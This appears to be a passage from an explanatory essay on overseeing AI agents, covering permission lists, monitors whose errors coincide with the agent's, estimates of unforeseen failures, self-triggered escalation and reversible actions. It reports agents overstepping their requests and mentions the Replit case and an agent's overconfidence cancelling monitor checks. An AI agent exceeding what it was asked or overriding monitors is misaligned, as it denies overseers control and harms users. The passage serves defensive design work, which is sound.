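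An agent can still do harm through actions the rules permit. Practitioners interviewed in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that no single layer of enforcement can be enough, because nobody can list every way an agent might fail. The usual remedy is to combine a short list of permitted actions with a monitor that checks everything else.

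Developers can also estimate how much they have failed to foresee. Suppose they find 25 kinds of failure in 2,000 test sessions, and ten of those kinds occurred only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next session reveals a new kind is about 10/2,000, or 0.5%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides an upper limit on this chance that remains valid however often a developer checks it and can be adjusted for a known difference between test tasks and real ones. The estimate can't account for unexpected changes in conditions, so it is most useful for deciding whether the rules are ready for ordinary use.

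### Monitors that make the same mistakes

Adding a monitor helps much less if it fails on the same cases as the agent or the reviewer, as when two frozen vanes outvoted the working one. Anthropic's experiment allows a rough check of this, because auto mode's classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers rejected six of those 116, but would have rejected about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's. Both apparently misjudged some of the same commands as harmless, so having a person review everything the classifier approved would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

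Hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier removes one source of shared error, but the two language models may still misread an ambiguous request in the same way. A check that doesn't interpret the request at all protects better against this. For example, storage software can refuse to delete any volume labelled "live" unless someone enters a separate code. Adding this lock to the classifier protects against deletions that both models misjudge, but not against mistakes in actions the lock doesn't check, such as sending a customer the wrong invoice.

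### Doubt as the only signal

The invoice shows why self-triggered escalation is still useful. Sending invoices may be the agent's job, so no rule forbids it, and a monitor that checks for deletions and leaked passwords would not flag it. If the agent notices that two customers share a name, its doubt may be the only warning.

Self-triggered escalation provides only a weak warning when the agent is confidently wrong. Yan tested this with a language model that sorts an agent's tools by their consequences, so that rules such as "never delete" apply to the right tools. Sorting errors let through 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. Referring low-confidence cases to the user reduced this only to 11% and raised the share of unnecessary stops from 4% to 7%.

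A developer can avoid relying on such a signal by letting the agent's doubt trigger extra questions but never letting its confidence cancel a check. Suppose the monitor in the table missed three novel actions, and the agent reports doubt about one of them and about 1% of the familiar actions the monitor did not flag. The extra questions cost about 50 and prevent an expected loss of about 210. If the agent's confidence could overrule the monitor, the agent would cancel every flag because it always reports a 0.1% chance of error, and the cost would return to 6,970.

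As in the Replit case, the agent also has to recognise when it is unsure of its permission, not just of its ability. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, treats requests for permission separately from requests for information and counts both too few and too many interventions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft favours referring only uncertain or higher-impact actions to people. In practice, a fixed rule would refer the high-impact actions, and the agent would refer any others it was unsure about.

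All these questions may still go to the same tired person, who may be overloaded or answer wrongly, so it is worth reducing the number of actions that need a question. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that only a tiny fraction of agents' actions are irreversible, and a fixed rule can reduce that fraction further. If a storage company keeps deleted volumes for a week, the loss from a mistaken deletion might be 20 instead of 1,000. Even in novel conditions, with a 20% chance of a mistake, the expected loss would be 0.2 × 20 = 4, which is less than the loss from asking a question. The agent could delete the volume without asking, and its false estimate of 0.1% would do little harm.
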